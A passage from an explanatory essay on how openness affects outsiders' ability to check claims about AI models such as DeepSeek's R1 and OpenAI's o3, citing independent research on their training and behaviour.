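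The research on DeepSeek's models supports his view. Without needing DeepSeek's permission, Liu and colleagues corrected the impression that reinforcement learning had created R1-Zero's rechecking, and nostalgebraist traced much of R1's supposed gibberish to what was probably a faulty installation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about o3's vocabulary in the same way, because OpenAI has not published the model or the details of its training.

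After Liu and colleagues discovered that common training programs favoured long wrong answers, each project still had to adopt the fix, and models already trained with the old code did not change. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own service in a day, but outsiders usually have to rely on its account of what was wrong.

DeepSeek released R1 openly but has not published the training data, so outsiders can study how the model behaves but can't read the examples it was trained on. A company that wants to retrain R1 safely has to discover its existing behaviors by testing, and will miss any it doesn't think to test for.
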